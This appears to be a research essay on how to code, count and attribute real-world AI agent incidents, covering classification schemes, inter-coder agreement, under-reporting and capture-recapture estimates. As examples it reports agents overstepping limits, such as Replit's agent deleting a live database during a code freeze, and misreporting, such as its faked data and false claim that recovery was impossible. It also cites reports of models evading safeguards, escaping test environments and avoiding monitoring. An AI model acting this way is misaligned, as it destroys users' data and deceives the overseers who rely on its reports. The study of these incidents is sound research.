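For the running example, the main count would cover generative agents that caused actual harm in ordinary use with no attacker involved. AIR has at most 34 such records from almost five years. Five of those involve assistants or systems that ask for approval, which leaves 29 that fit the definition of an agent used here. AIID's tag leads to about 21 cases in which ordinary work went wrong, counting Operator's purchase and the Replit deletion, but some of those are near misses. Many events are probably in both collections, so combining them would not double the total. Even if every report named the model, 29 incidents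 spread over ten models would come to about three each.

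## Classifying incidents so that two people would agree

With about three incidents per model, one misread report can change a model's count by a third. A study therefore needs labels that a second person would also choose after reading the same reports. Several organisations have published classification schemes, but most focus on the harm or its general cause, whereas the running example depends on what the agent did when it met an obstacle.

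### What the existing schemes record

Two schemes have long been associated with AIID, the first of which comes from CSET. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET recognises an AI harm only if somebody or something was harmed in a way that links directly to an AI system's behaviour. Its annotators also judge the system's autonomy. At level 1 the system operates with no human oversight at the time, at level 2 a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 the system makes suggestions and a person decides.

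The other scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF*. This is a sensible way to handle news reports that give little detail. The labels suit older systems better than agents. The most common known goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, while annotators had marked code generation as a potential goal in only one. Coverage is also incomplete. Of the more than 750 incidents reviewed in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels.

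MIT's machine-made labels cover far more of AIID. They include broad risk categories, which MIT calls domains, and a causal scheme that records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

Governments may eventually collect reports in a common format. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for the OECD, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory criteria include severity, type of harm and the AI system's relation to the incident. The system's name, version and level of autonomy are optional, so a valid report could leave out most of what a study of agents needs.

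AIR's fields come closer, but Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records did not describe how safeguards performed, and they could not establish the agent's tool access for any record.

METR grades its cases on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception covers the steps it took to hide what it did. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The overreach scale is useful when an agent deliberately gets around a restriction, but it doesn't cover honest mistakes.

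*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from AIAAIC and AIID into 12 types of failure in the interaction between people and agents. One type, "boundary violation", covers incidents in which agents acted beyond what their users understood they had delegated. Wang and colleagues considered finer details, such as whether the agent needed approval, but incident reports rarely gave these details consistently, so they used only two levels of autonomy, low and high.

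### One deletion, several sets of labels

The Replit deletion shows how differently these schemes can classify the same event. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible.

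| Scheme | Labels for the Replit deletion | Who assigned them |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | Language model |
| MIT domain | Lack of capability or robustness | Language model |
| AIM | Economic or property harm and reputational harm; tasks are content generation and chatbot interaction | Language model |
| AIR | Semi-autonomous; realised harm | Human curator |
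| CSET and GMF | None on the AIID record | Nobody |
| METR | Not among its 44 cases | Nobody |

No label in the table mentions the freeze, although it is the most important fact for the running example.

The labels also don't convert into one another. Kumar and colleagues call the agent semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but was working on a task Lemkin had given it. CSET's level would depend on whether Lemkin was watching and could have stepped in, so the same agent could be level 1 or level 2. AIR's label doesn't show which, so a researcher has to go back to the reports.

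MIT's domain label, "Lack of capability or robustness", is risky for a study of capability because it already contains a judgement about why the database disappeared. The agent ran its commands successfully despite instructions not to change anything, which fits disregard for instructions at least as well as lack of ability. A researcher who counted only incidents with this label would select cases partly by their supposed connection to capability and then test for that connection.

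Even careful coders could disagree if they read different accounts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", but AIID's record indicates that recovery was possible and that the agent's false claim delayed it. OECD's AIM entry dates from the day after the incident, which may explain the difference. It also attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", whereas CSET treats unintentional AI failures and intentional misuse as separate mechanisms. CSET accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once, so a coding sheet that allows only one cause would force an arbitrary choice here.

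### How often coders agree

The share of incidents that two coders label the same way is a misleading measure of agreement when one label is rare. Suppose two people read the same 100 reports, each label 10 of them as involving a deliberate restriction, and agree on 90 reports overall. If both had handed out their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most reports would get a "no" from both.

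Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low figure is fair because both coders flagged only five of the 15 reports that at least one of them flagged. For ordered ratings such as severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 1 and 4 much more than one between 2 and 3.

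MIT published a test of its incident labels in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 AIID incidents under the tracker's five schemes. They used only the reports and followed the same instructions as the language model. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 on harm severity, which is "fair" on the usual scale, and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act, which is "moderate". The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one label for each rating.

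MIT compared eight language models with that consensus: four Claude models, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. Several matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on severity, domain and cause. On the 24 narrower risk categories, the leading models fell short by a margin too small to mean much. Classifying incidents under the EU AI Act was much harder, and four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on every scheme.

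This is encouraging for anyone labeling thousands of incidents, but it is weak evidence. The test used only 10 incidents, so for schemes with one rating per incident, a single changed label moves the match rate by 10 percentage points. The 100 severity ratings came from the same 10 incidents, each rated for 10 types of harm. MIT also tuned the instructions on the incidents it used to measure the improvement, and it plans to hold some back next time.

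The comparison also slightly favors the models. MIT measured the humans against each other, but measured the models against labels that the humans had already discussed and corrected, so a model can beat a kappa of 0.31 without being a better judge than either reviewer. The pilot also provides almost no evidence about agents in particular. If 6% of AIID's records involve agents, a random sample of 10 would contain fewer than one on average.

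Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer and the author gave the same label to all 20 incidents they both coded, for a kappa of 1.00. With so few incidents, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 14%. Wang and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 on 50 candidates, but deciding whether to include an incident and, if not, why, is relatively simple. Kumar and colleagues rightly decided not to report a kappa for AIR, because the second person who checked every record could see the existing labels.

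Better information helps coders agree, though perhaps least on the kind of label the running example needs. The coders in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) had the agents' full working records, which incident reports almost never include. After five rounds on a sample of 50 records, they reached a kappa of 0.85. They still treated their findings on depth of thinking and adaptability as less certain, because those labels depend on judging how the agent reasoned. Handling an unexpected obstacle is a form of adaptability, and a coder working from news stories has far less evidence for judging it.

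### What coding errors do to a rare class

Suppose 6% of 1,000 records are agent incidents. A coder catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent incident** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| **Other record** | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| **Total** | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

The coder labels about 95% of all records correctly, but only 54 of the 101 flagged records, or about 53%, are agent incidents. Kappa between the coder's labels and the correct ones is 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement on the usual scale, so it does little to reveal the problem either.

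The false flags do more harm than the misses. If the coder caught every agent incident but still wrongly flagged 5% of the other records, only 56% of the flagged records would be correct. If the coder missed the same six incidents but wrongly flagged only 1% of the other records, 85% would be correct. The easiest fix is to have someone reread the 101 flagged records more carefully.

Missed incidents need a different check, because researchers don't usually reread the records that a search passed over. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed almost 230 relevant incidents, or about a quarter of the total. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots with little autonomy, so the figure may differ for a narrower study.

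Coding errors usually make a real link look weaker. Two equally used models might have 10 and 30 true agent incidents, and each might also appear in 200 records of other kinds, such as deepfakes. The coder from the table would count 19 incidents for the first model (9 real and 10 false) and 37 for the second (27 real and 10 false), so a threefold difference would shrink to about twofold. If the coder missed incidents at the same rate for both models but counted no false ones, the ratio would on average stay at three.

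Errors can also create a link where none exists. Suppose both models have 10 true agent incidents, but one model comes from a famous company and appears in 600 other records, while the other appears in 100. The same coder would count 39 incidents for the famous model and 14 for the other. The error rates are the same for both models, so the whole difference comes from the number of unrelated records. Since famous companies make many of the highest-scoring models, these errors could make it look as if capable models cause more incidents.

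The coder's expectations can have the same effect. A coder who knows that a model scored well at overcoming obstacles may read a vague report as a case of the agent forcing its way past one.

### A coding sheet for obstacles

Five fields are enough to classify incidents for a study of the running example, which doesn't need a complete theory of AI harm. The table shows each field's value for the Replit deletion.

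| Field | Possible answers | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle met** | Technical fault; deliberate restriction; both; none; unclear | Deliberate restriction (the freeze) |
| **What the agent tried** | Stopped or asked; repeated a failed step; found another way; ignored the obstacle; unclear | Ignored the obstacle |
| **Authority** | Permitted; forbidden; nobody had said; unclear | Forbidden |
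| **Result** | Got past the obstacle, yes or no; harm realised, near miss or none; unclear | Got past it; harm realised |
| **Strength of evidence** | Logs or an investigation; statements by those involved; second-hand reports only | Statements by those involved |

Coders could dispute some of these answers. The freeze evidently didn't stop the agent from running its commands, so one coder might say the agent met no obstacle. The instructions should settle such questions in advance, for example by stating that an explicit order counts as a restriction. The agent may also have run into a technical fault before the deletion, but the accounts cited here don't establish that. The instructions must also accept "unclear" as an answer, because coders without that option will guess.

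The evidence field matters because AIID records public allegations and doesn't rule on every factual claim, as Atherton and McGregor explain. Much of the Replit account comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's own replies when he questioned it. Those replies are poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it describes what happened. Coders should copy the sentence that supports each answer, as GMF's annotators do, so that a colleague can check it.

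Two people should code every incident without seeing each other's answers. With only a few dozen incidents, this might take a few days. They should first practise on incidents that the study won't use, and revise the instructions where they disagree. Paeth and colleagues warn that better definitions and examples reduce such disagreement but don't remove it. Once the study incidents are coded, the researchers should calculate kappa for each field before any discussion, and then have a third person settle the differences. They should also publish the uncertainty in each kappa. If two coders agree on 24 of 30 incidents and would have agreed on half by chance, kappa is 0.6, but the plausible range is roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

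The coders also shouldn't know which model was involved, so somebody else can black out the names of the company, product and model before coding starts. This should help with obscure cases, but most coders will recognise one as famous as Replit's from the code freeze alone. It also won't remove the false flags that accumulate around famous companies.

Researchers should keep both coders' original answers and repeat the analysis with the disputed incidents coded each way. With 30 incidents, five or six disputes could reverse the result.

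## Estimating how many incidents are never recorded

Careful coding can't correct for incidents that were never recorded. Atherton, AIID's editor, told Time that all the reporting worldwide covers only a fraction of the harm people experience, and the OECD acknowledges that AIM probably contains only a subset of incidents. Researchers studying agents need to know roughly what fraction of incidents is recorded and, more importantly, whether that fraction is the same for every agent.

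### Six points at which an incident can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database record. For each filter, the table gives an invented agent incident that fails to pass it.

| Filter | What has to happen | An incident that drops out | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Somebody notices the harm | An agent overwrites a column of customer data with plausible figures | Quiet errors |
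| **Attribution** | Somebody realises that an AI system was involved | An agent crashes a service from an engineer's account, and the firm blames the engineer | Harm that looks like ordinary human or software error |
| **Recording** | Evidence of the harm exists and survives | An agent erases a drive along with the log of its own commands | Harm to people without logs or backups |
| **Disclosure** | The evidence reaches somebody who reports it | A bank restores its files and tells nobody | Harm inside companies |
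| **Capture** | The report enters the database | A shop owner describes the damage on a Portuguese forum that no editor reads | Local, obscure and non-English cases |
| **Scope** | The report fits the database's definition | An agent deletes the wrong folder by honest mistake, which METR's list excludes | Depends on the database |

Detection can fail even in a laboratory. Scientific American reported that when agents went beyond their instructions in an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute had no purpose-built monitoring to watch the runs in real time. Most offices that use agents probably watch them less closely than the institute did.

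The number of AI incidents recorded depends heavily on whether people attribute them to AI. Atherton's roundup includes a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service in mainland China, in which Amazon's coding tool Kiro reportedly played a part. Cloud services go down for many reasons, and this outage would not have counted as an AI incident if nobody had connected it with Kiro.

People who know about an incident may have good reasons not to report it. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of aviation records, cites interviews with pilots in Greece who held back incident reports because they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers. An engineer who gave an agent too much access to a live database has similar reasons to keep quiet. Companies don't often volunteer reports either. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents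 with the involved companies' filings with the US financial regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. The filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so the companies didn't necessarily conceal the rest, but researchers can't rely on companies to report what their systems do.

The losses multiply. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 incidents happen and half of those remaining pass each filter:

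*1,000 → 500 → 250 → 125 → 63 → 31 → 16*

If each filter passes half of the incidents that reach it, fewer than 2% become records, although no single filter is especially strict. The one-half rate is a placeholder, and real pass rates probably differ a lot between filters. Fewer than one in five of the cheating cases METR found made it onto its list, whereas about 90% of AIR's leads passed the requirement for a retrievable source.

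### How many agent incidents are missing

The most striking evidence that public lists miss agent incidents comes from the news site Axios. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had got around safeguards, escaped test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Public lists of agent incidents are far shorter. METR's has 44 cases, Manifold's ledger has 59, and AIID's agent tag covered at least 58 by late November.

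The two figures cover different things, so dividing 59 by, say, 20,000 does not show that the public hears of 0.3% of agent incidents. The cases in the Axios report include failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, and most of the cases caused no known real-world harm. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large number of cases.

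Nobody outside the companies knows what share of them involved real harm in ordinary use and so belongs in a study of realised harm. If the share were 1% of 20,000 cases, there would be 200 such incidents, far more than the 29 in AIR, but if it were 0.1%, there would be only 20. The Axios report is therefore good evidence that companies hold a great many relevant records that outsiders can't see, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many harmful incidents are missing.

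Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025. They combined OpenAI's figure for the share of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots and how often the chatbots respond badly. AIID has two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025, or 0.8 and 1.5 records per million such conversations.

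Mengesha and colleagues allow for an error of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate, so the apparent near-doubling of the reporting rate could be an artefact. The databases also mostly record deaths and injuries, which presumably followed only a small share of the conversations. Still, the example shows that a common, private and usually minor harm can happen millions of times and produce almost no records. Small agent failures are likely to go unrecorded too. If an agent saves a report in the wrong folder, the user just moves it. Because the recorded incidents are overwhelmingly severe, a study based on them should limit its conclusions to severe incidents.

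### Unequal reporting does more damage than low reporting

Agents can still be compared when few incidents are reported, as long as the reporting probability is the same for all of them, although smaller counts are more exposed to chance. Suppose instead that two agents each carry out 10 million tasks and cause 500 incidents, but 2% of the first agent's incidents are recorded and 6% of the second's. The databases then contain 10 records for the first agent and 30 for the second, so the second looks three times as dangerous even though both caused the same number of incidents. Publicity alone could plausibly produce such a gap. In the illustration with six filters, raising the pass rates of just two, disclosure and capture, from 50% to 87% each would raise the share of incidents recorded from 1.6% to 4.7%.

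Medical researchers have had the same problem. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people among those deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 among the others, a ratio of 1.5. After allowing for missed cases, the rates rose to 0.76 and 0.44, a ratio of about 1.7. The original lists evidently included about 75% of cases in the deployed group and 86% in the other, and even this modest gap in coverage made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. Reporting of agent incidents is almost certainly much patchier.

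Some of the differences between agents come from their developers' disclosure policies, as METR's reliance on Anthropic's system cards showed. OpenAI changed its own policy on 16 September 2026, when it introduced a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour and disclosed six previously unreported incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, in which a model under test couldn't find the public data it needed, uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite that file as a source. If OpenAI keeps to the framework, a larger share of its agents' incidents will be recorded than before, and perhaps a larger share than for competitors that disclose less. A comparison that didn't adjust for this would make OpenAI's agents look worse because the company disclosed more.

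Dramatic incidents are also more likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues expect coverage to be best for sudden, novel and obviously AI-related harm to articulate English-speaking consumers, such as a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral, and worst for slow, diffuse harm to people with few resources. An incident has a good chance of being recorded if an agent deletes a start-up founder's database, since the founder probably has a social media following, but very little chance if an agent gradually corrupts a small charity's donor list.

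Language and region have a similar effect. A reportedly manipulated video using the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić dates from 2023, but it got an AIID number only in early 2026, after Atherton had searched Balkan sources. That case didn't involve an agent, but an agent incident covered only in Croatian could easily go unrecorded for as long. Such delays would distort a comparison between an agent sold mostly to American software firms and one sold mostly in south-eastern Europe.

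Differences in detection are hardest to deal with when the capability itself causes them. In the running example, an agent that can't get past an obstacle may try one thing after another and leave a visible mess. A more capable agent may unlock the folder, finish the job and give its user no reason to look further, even if somebody had locked the folder on purpose. Detection would then become less likely as the score rises, and capable agents would look safer than they are. The fame of many high-scoring models has the opposite effect. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, and they could hide a real link between scores and incidents in a study that finds none.

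### Press attention changes over time

Mengesha and colleagues correctly argue that stable biases cancel out when researchers compare one period with another, but press attention to AI has not been stable.

The OECD has compared AIM's counts with the total volume of AI news, but its accounts of the result differ. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing while their rate relative to all AI-related events remained stable. The two statements may refer to different periods.

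A falling share does not show that AI is becoming safer. The denominator is the number of AI-related events in the news, which grows whenever a company launches a product or its stock price jumps, so the share could halve without any change in how often AI systems cause harm.

Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some have gained share of coverage, some have lost it, and others have come and gone. Records of one type of harm may therefore increase only because journalists have become interested in it. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even though such accidents became less frequent.

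*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing trends in AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. The study suggests, without measuring it, that under-reporting heavily dominates. For example, the Replit database deletion made headlines in July 2025, but similar deletions probably won't once they are common. If so, a smaller share of incidents will be recorded for newer models than for older ones, which would again make capability appear to reduce harm. Comparing models that people used during the same months avoids most of this problem.

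### Estimating the total from two lists

There is a standard method for estimating how many cases are missing from incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, tag them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have tags. The method is called capture-recapture, and the simplest formula is:

*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of incidents on two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. Suppose one database has 40 agent incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The first database contains 12 of the second one's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 40 records imply a total of 100. Together the databases hold 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 are missing from both.

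The estimate depends heavily on *m*. If the researcher overlooks two of the matches, it rises to 120, and if three unrelated pairs are counted as matches, it falls to 80. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, they told their language model to keep records apart if it was unsure, because a wrong match loses an incident while a missed match leaves a duplicate. That rule is reasonable for building a list of incidents, but in capture-recapture every missed match makes the estimate too high. The two lists also need the same scope. METR's list of deliberate oversteps would share very few incidents with a list of honest mistakes, so the formula would produce an enormous and meaningless total.

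The formula's most serious problem is that it assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AIID and AIM both rely mainly on news articles, and Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially. Allmendinger and colleagues could match some records across the three databases because they linked to the same article.

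Suppose that 1,000 agent incidents happened but only 100 reached the press. One database includes 40 of those 100, and the other independently includes 30. They would share about 12, so the formula would give an estimate of 100 (40 × 30 / 12). That matches the number of incidents in the press but misses the other 900. If both databases had instead drawn at random from all 1,000 incidents, they would have shared only one or two. Two lists built from news can help to estimate losses at the capture stage, but not losses at detection, attribution, recording or disclosure.

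Using a different agent list doesn't necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases to build AIR, so its overlap with AIID is partly a result of copying. Even lists with entirely separate sources would overlap too much, because they are all likely to include a spectacular case like Replit's and may all omit a dull one. This also lowers the estimate.

Researchers who merge databases often don't publish how many incidents the databases share, which is needed to estimate how many were never recorded. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These counts exclude duplicates, so they don't show the overlap. It is better to record every database in which each incident appears. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along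 the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this with a row of ones and zeros for each incident, one digit per reporting system. Incidents with only zeros are those no system reported, and the model estimates their number separately for each period or region.

A study of agents could in principle do the same for each developer to find out whether famous companies' incidents are more likely to reach the lists, but there are too few incidents. With about three per model, the overlap between lists will often be one or zero, and because the formula divides by the overlap, it gives no estimate when the overlap is zero. More sophisticated models don't remove the uncertainty. In the ALS study, six of them gave totals for the deployed group ranging from 40 to 53 cases.

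Capture-recapture is still worth doing for all agent incidents together if the researcher checks the matches by hand. The result is probably a minimum. A much better estimate would need a second list that doesn't depend on the press, such as incidents from a random sample of firms that use agents.

### Recent months are always incomplete

Some incidents are missing only because they aren't public yet. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that in Manifold's ledger, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. An incident that began ten weeks before the database was downloaded therefore has only about an even chance of being public by then, even if the company will eventually disclose it.

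The true delay is probably longer. A ledger can include only incidents that have already been disclosed, so the median omits the slowest disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues found a wider spread across AI incidents of all kinds. Among incidents with both dates known, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after for 25% of them. Researchers who sort records by database date may therefore place an incident in the wrong quarter or year, and link it to a model that didn't exist when the harm began.

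Disclosures also tend to arrive in batches, as OpenAI's six did. A monthly chart can look flat until a company publishes its backlog, which raises the counts for several past months at once.

The six-month window suggested earlier for AIID solves part of the problem. It misses the incidents that take longest to be disclosed, which is acceptable in a comparison if the developers are about equally slow to disclose. Researchers can also download the database again later and measure how much the counts for older months have grown. If a typical month has 10 agent incidents after three months and 14 after nine, they could multiply the count for a three-month-old month by 1.4 to estimate what it will be at nine months. This correction assumes that disclosure continues at its old pace. OpenAI's new framework may well have changed that pace for its own agents, so the most recent counts should be reported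 separately from the main comparison and marked as provisional.

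## Matching an incident to a model and its capability score

To compare incidents with capability scores, a researcher has to match each incident to a score. This requires identifying the model behind the product in the news story, the model's version, its scaffold and permissions, and the safeguards in force, then finding a published score for that combination. If any step fails, the incident either drops out of the comparison or enters it with the wrong score.

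### From the product to a scored configuration

The product is usually the easiest part to identify, because the people harmed know what they were using. Agent incident records name it more often than AIID records as a whole, most of which name no specific tool for 2025. The product is hardest to identify in misuse cases, since the victim of a deepfake scam rarely knows which program made the video. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and found no named provider or deployer for 1,706 of the 3,828 that involved malicious actors or misuse.

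The company that sells a product often didn't build the model inside it. In their main analysis, Allmendinger and colleagues linked each incident to the organisations that provided or deployed the whole system, but not to the maker of an underlying general-purpose model. They were studying whether companies had warned investors of such risks, and their results didn't change when they counted the model makers too, which added 53 incidents to the original 1,901. A study of capability has to identify the underlying model, because the score belongs to the model. The figure of 53 understates how often products run on another company's model, because Allmendinger and colleagues covered only companies that file with the US financial regulator, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

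Coders can at least identify the product's provider. The two language models that coded the incidents agreed closely on the provider (kappa of 0.86 to 0.92) and less closely on the deployer (0.66 to 0.84). They worked from the news articles instead of the databases' own labels, which can misidentify the deployer. For example, when hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts, AIID listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

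Even a report that names the model may not identify the version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o far more flattering but did not change the model's name. If a report omits the version, a researcher who knows the correct date of the incident can look up what the product was running that day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public list of scores, gained four OpenAI models between November 2025 and April 2026, so a date that is wrong by a few months can shift an incident by two or three versions. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. When they dated every incident by its database entry instead, 106 incidents whose harm began before a corporate filing wrongly appeared to come after it. The same error could match an incident to the wrong model.

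The scaffold in a test often differs from the one a customer uses, and the difference can greatly affect performance. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, sometimes a generic one and sometimes a commercial product such as Claude Code, and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite tests in which adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%.

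An agent's permissions probably matter even more for harm, and a capability score doesn't include them. An agent in a properly sealed test can destroy only the test environment. In the DataTalks.Club deletion, Claude Code reportedly had access to the live site through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers.

Safeguards can also differ between the test and the product. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without some of its usual restrictions. Scores from an unrestricted version help estimate what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But the product may refuse the same command or ask for approval, and so cause fewer incidents than one would expect from the score. Scores can also understate the capability of a model that refuses a lot, because evaluators often grade a refusal as a failure.

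Finally, a model may be fully identified but have no score. AIID's record of the cybersecurity test that reached a real company names Claude Opus 4.7, which is as precise as public reports get. But in summer 2026, METR still listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. METR publishes these scores only for public models, so incidents involving unreleased models, such as the research model that scanned about 9,000 targets, usually can't be included in the comparison.

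### How often the match succeeds

Manifold's ledger of 59 agent incidents gives the best available estimate of how often an incident can be matched to a specific model. The exact model and version are public for 12% of the incidents (about seven), and the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is public for 3% (about two). IT Brew reports that the disclosures left 92% of the core details of the agents' setups at least partly hidden, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause.

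The seven incidents are probably not typical. An AI company that investigates its own model can read the version from its logs, whereas a small firm that has lost its database may know only the product's name. A study limited to fully identified models would therefore over-represent incidents at AI companies, many of them during tests, and under-represent ordinary use.

The table shows an attempt to match each of six incidents from ordinary agent use to a model and its capability score. Details of the Replit case come from the accounts cited earlier, and those of the other five come from Atherton's short summaries. "Not given" means that these sources lack the detail, though fuller reports may include it.

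| Incident | Product or agent | Model family | Version | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit deletion** | Replit's coding agent | Not given | Not given | A live database, during a freeze |
| **Matplotlib blog post** | An agent called MJ Rathbun | Not given | Not given | A means of publishing online |
| **DataTalks.Club deletion** | Claude Code | Claude, from the product's name | Not given | Live servers, database and backups |
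| **Erased D: drive** | Google Antigravity | Not given | Not given | The user's whole drive |
| **Lost family photos** | Claude Cowork | Claude, from the product's name | Not given | A folder with 15 years of photos |
| **PocketOS deletion** | Cursor | Not given | Not given | The live database, during work on a test environment |

None of these six accounts is enough to choose a score. They contain more about permissions than about models, because the damage shows part of what the agent could access, though not whether the user meant to grant that access. The only safeguard in any of them is Replit's freeze, which was an instruction and evidently not a technical barrier.

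The easiest remedy is to read the original reports and then ask the people involved. A developer who lost a database can often find the model's name in the tool's settings or on a bill. This won't work for every incident, but identifying the model version in even ten more would more than double the number of matched incidents in a ledger like Manifold's.

Some incidents will remain unmatched, and how a study treats them affects the result. For example, two equally used models might have 12 and 4 recorded incidents, but half of each model's records might lack the version.

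| Treatment of the unmatched records | Model A | Model B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True counts** | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| **Split equally between the models** | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| **Dropped** | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| **Dropped, but A's version is known in 75% of cases and B's in 25%** | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Splitting incidents with an unknown model version equally between the two models hides much of the difference between them. Dropping these incidents is safe only if the version is missing equally often for both models, which seems unlikely when some developers disclose far more than others. It is better to keep the range of scores for every version that Claude Code could have been running on the day of the incident. If those scores are similar, the researcher can still use the incident.

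### Which score to use

An advantage of a general index is that it does not depend on any single test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The case for combining them is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is built from them, but its lowest correlation with any one benchmark is only 0.46.

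These correlations may overstate how well the index would rank the agents in an incident study. Epoch AI points out that models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any benchmark, and some of its data run from 2019 to 2025. Most agents with recorded incidents date from 2025 or 2026, so close together that benchmarks could rank them differently. A high place on the index also doesn't guarantee good everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

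METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, lets the model attempt it several times, and fits a curve of this form:

*log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)*

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended.

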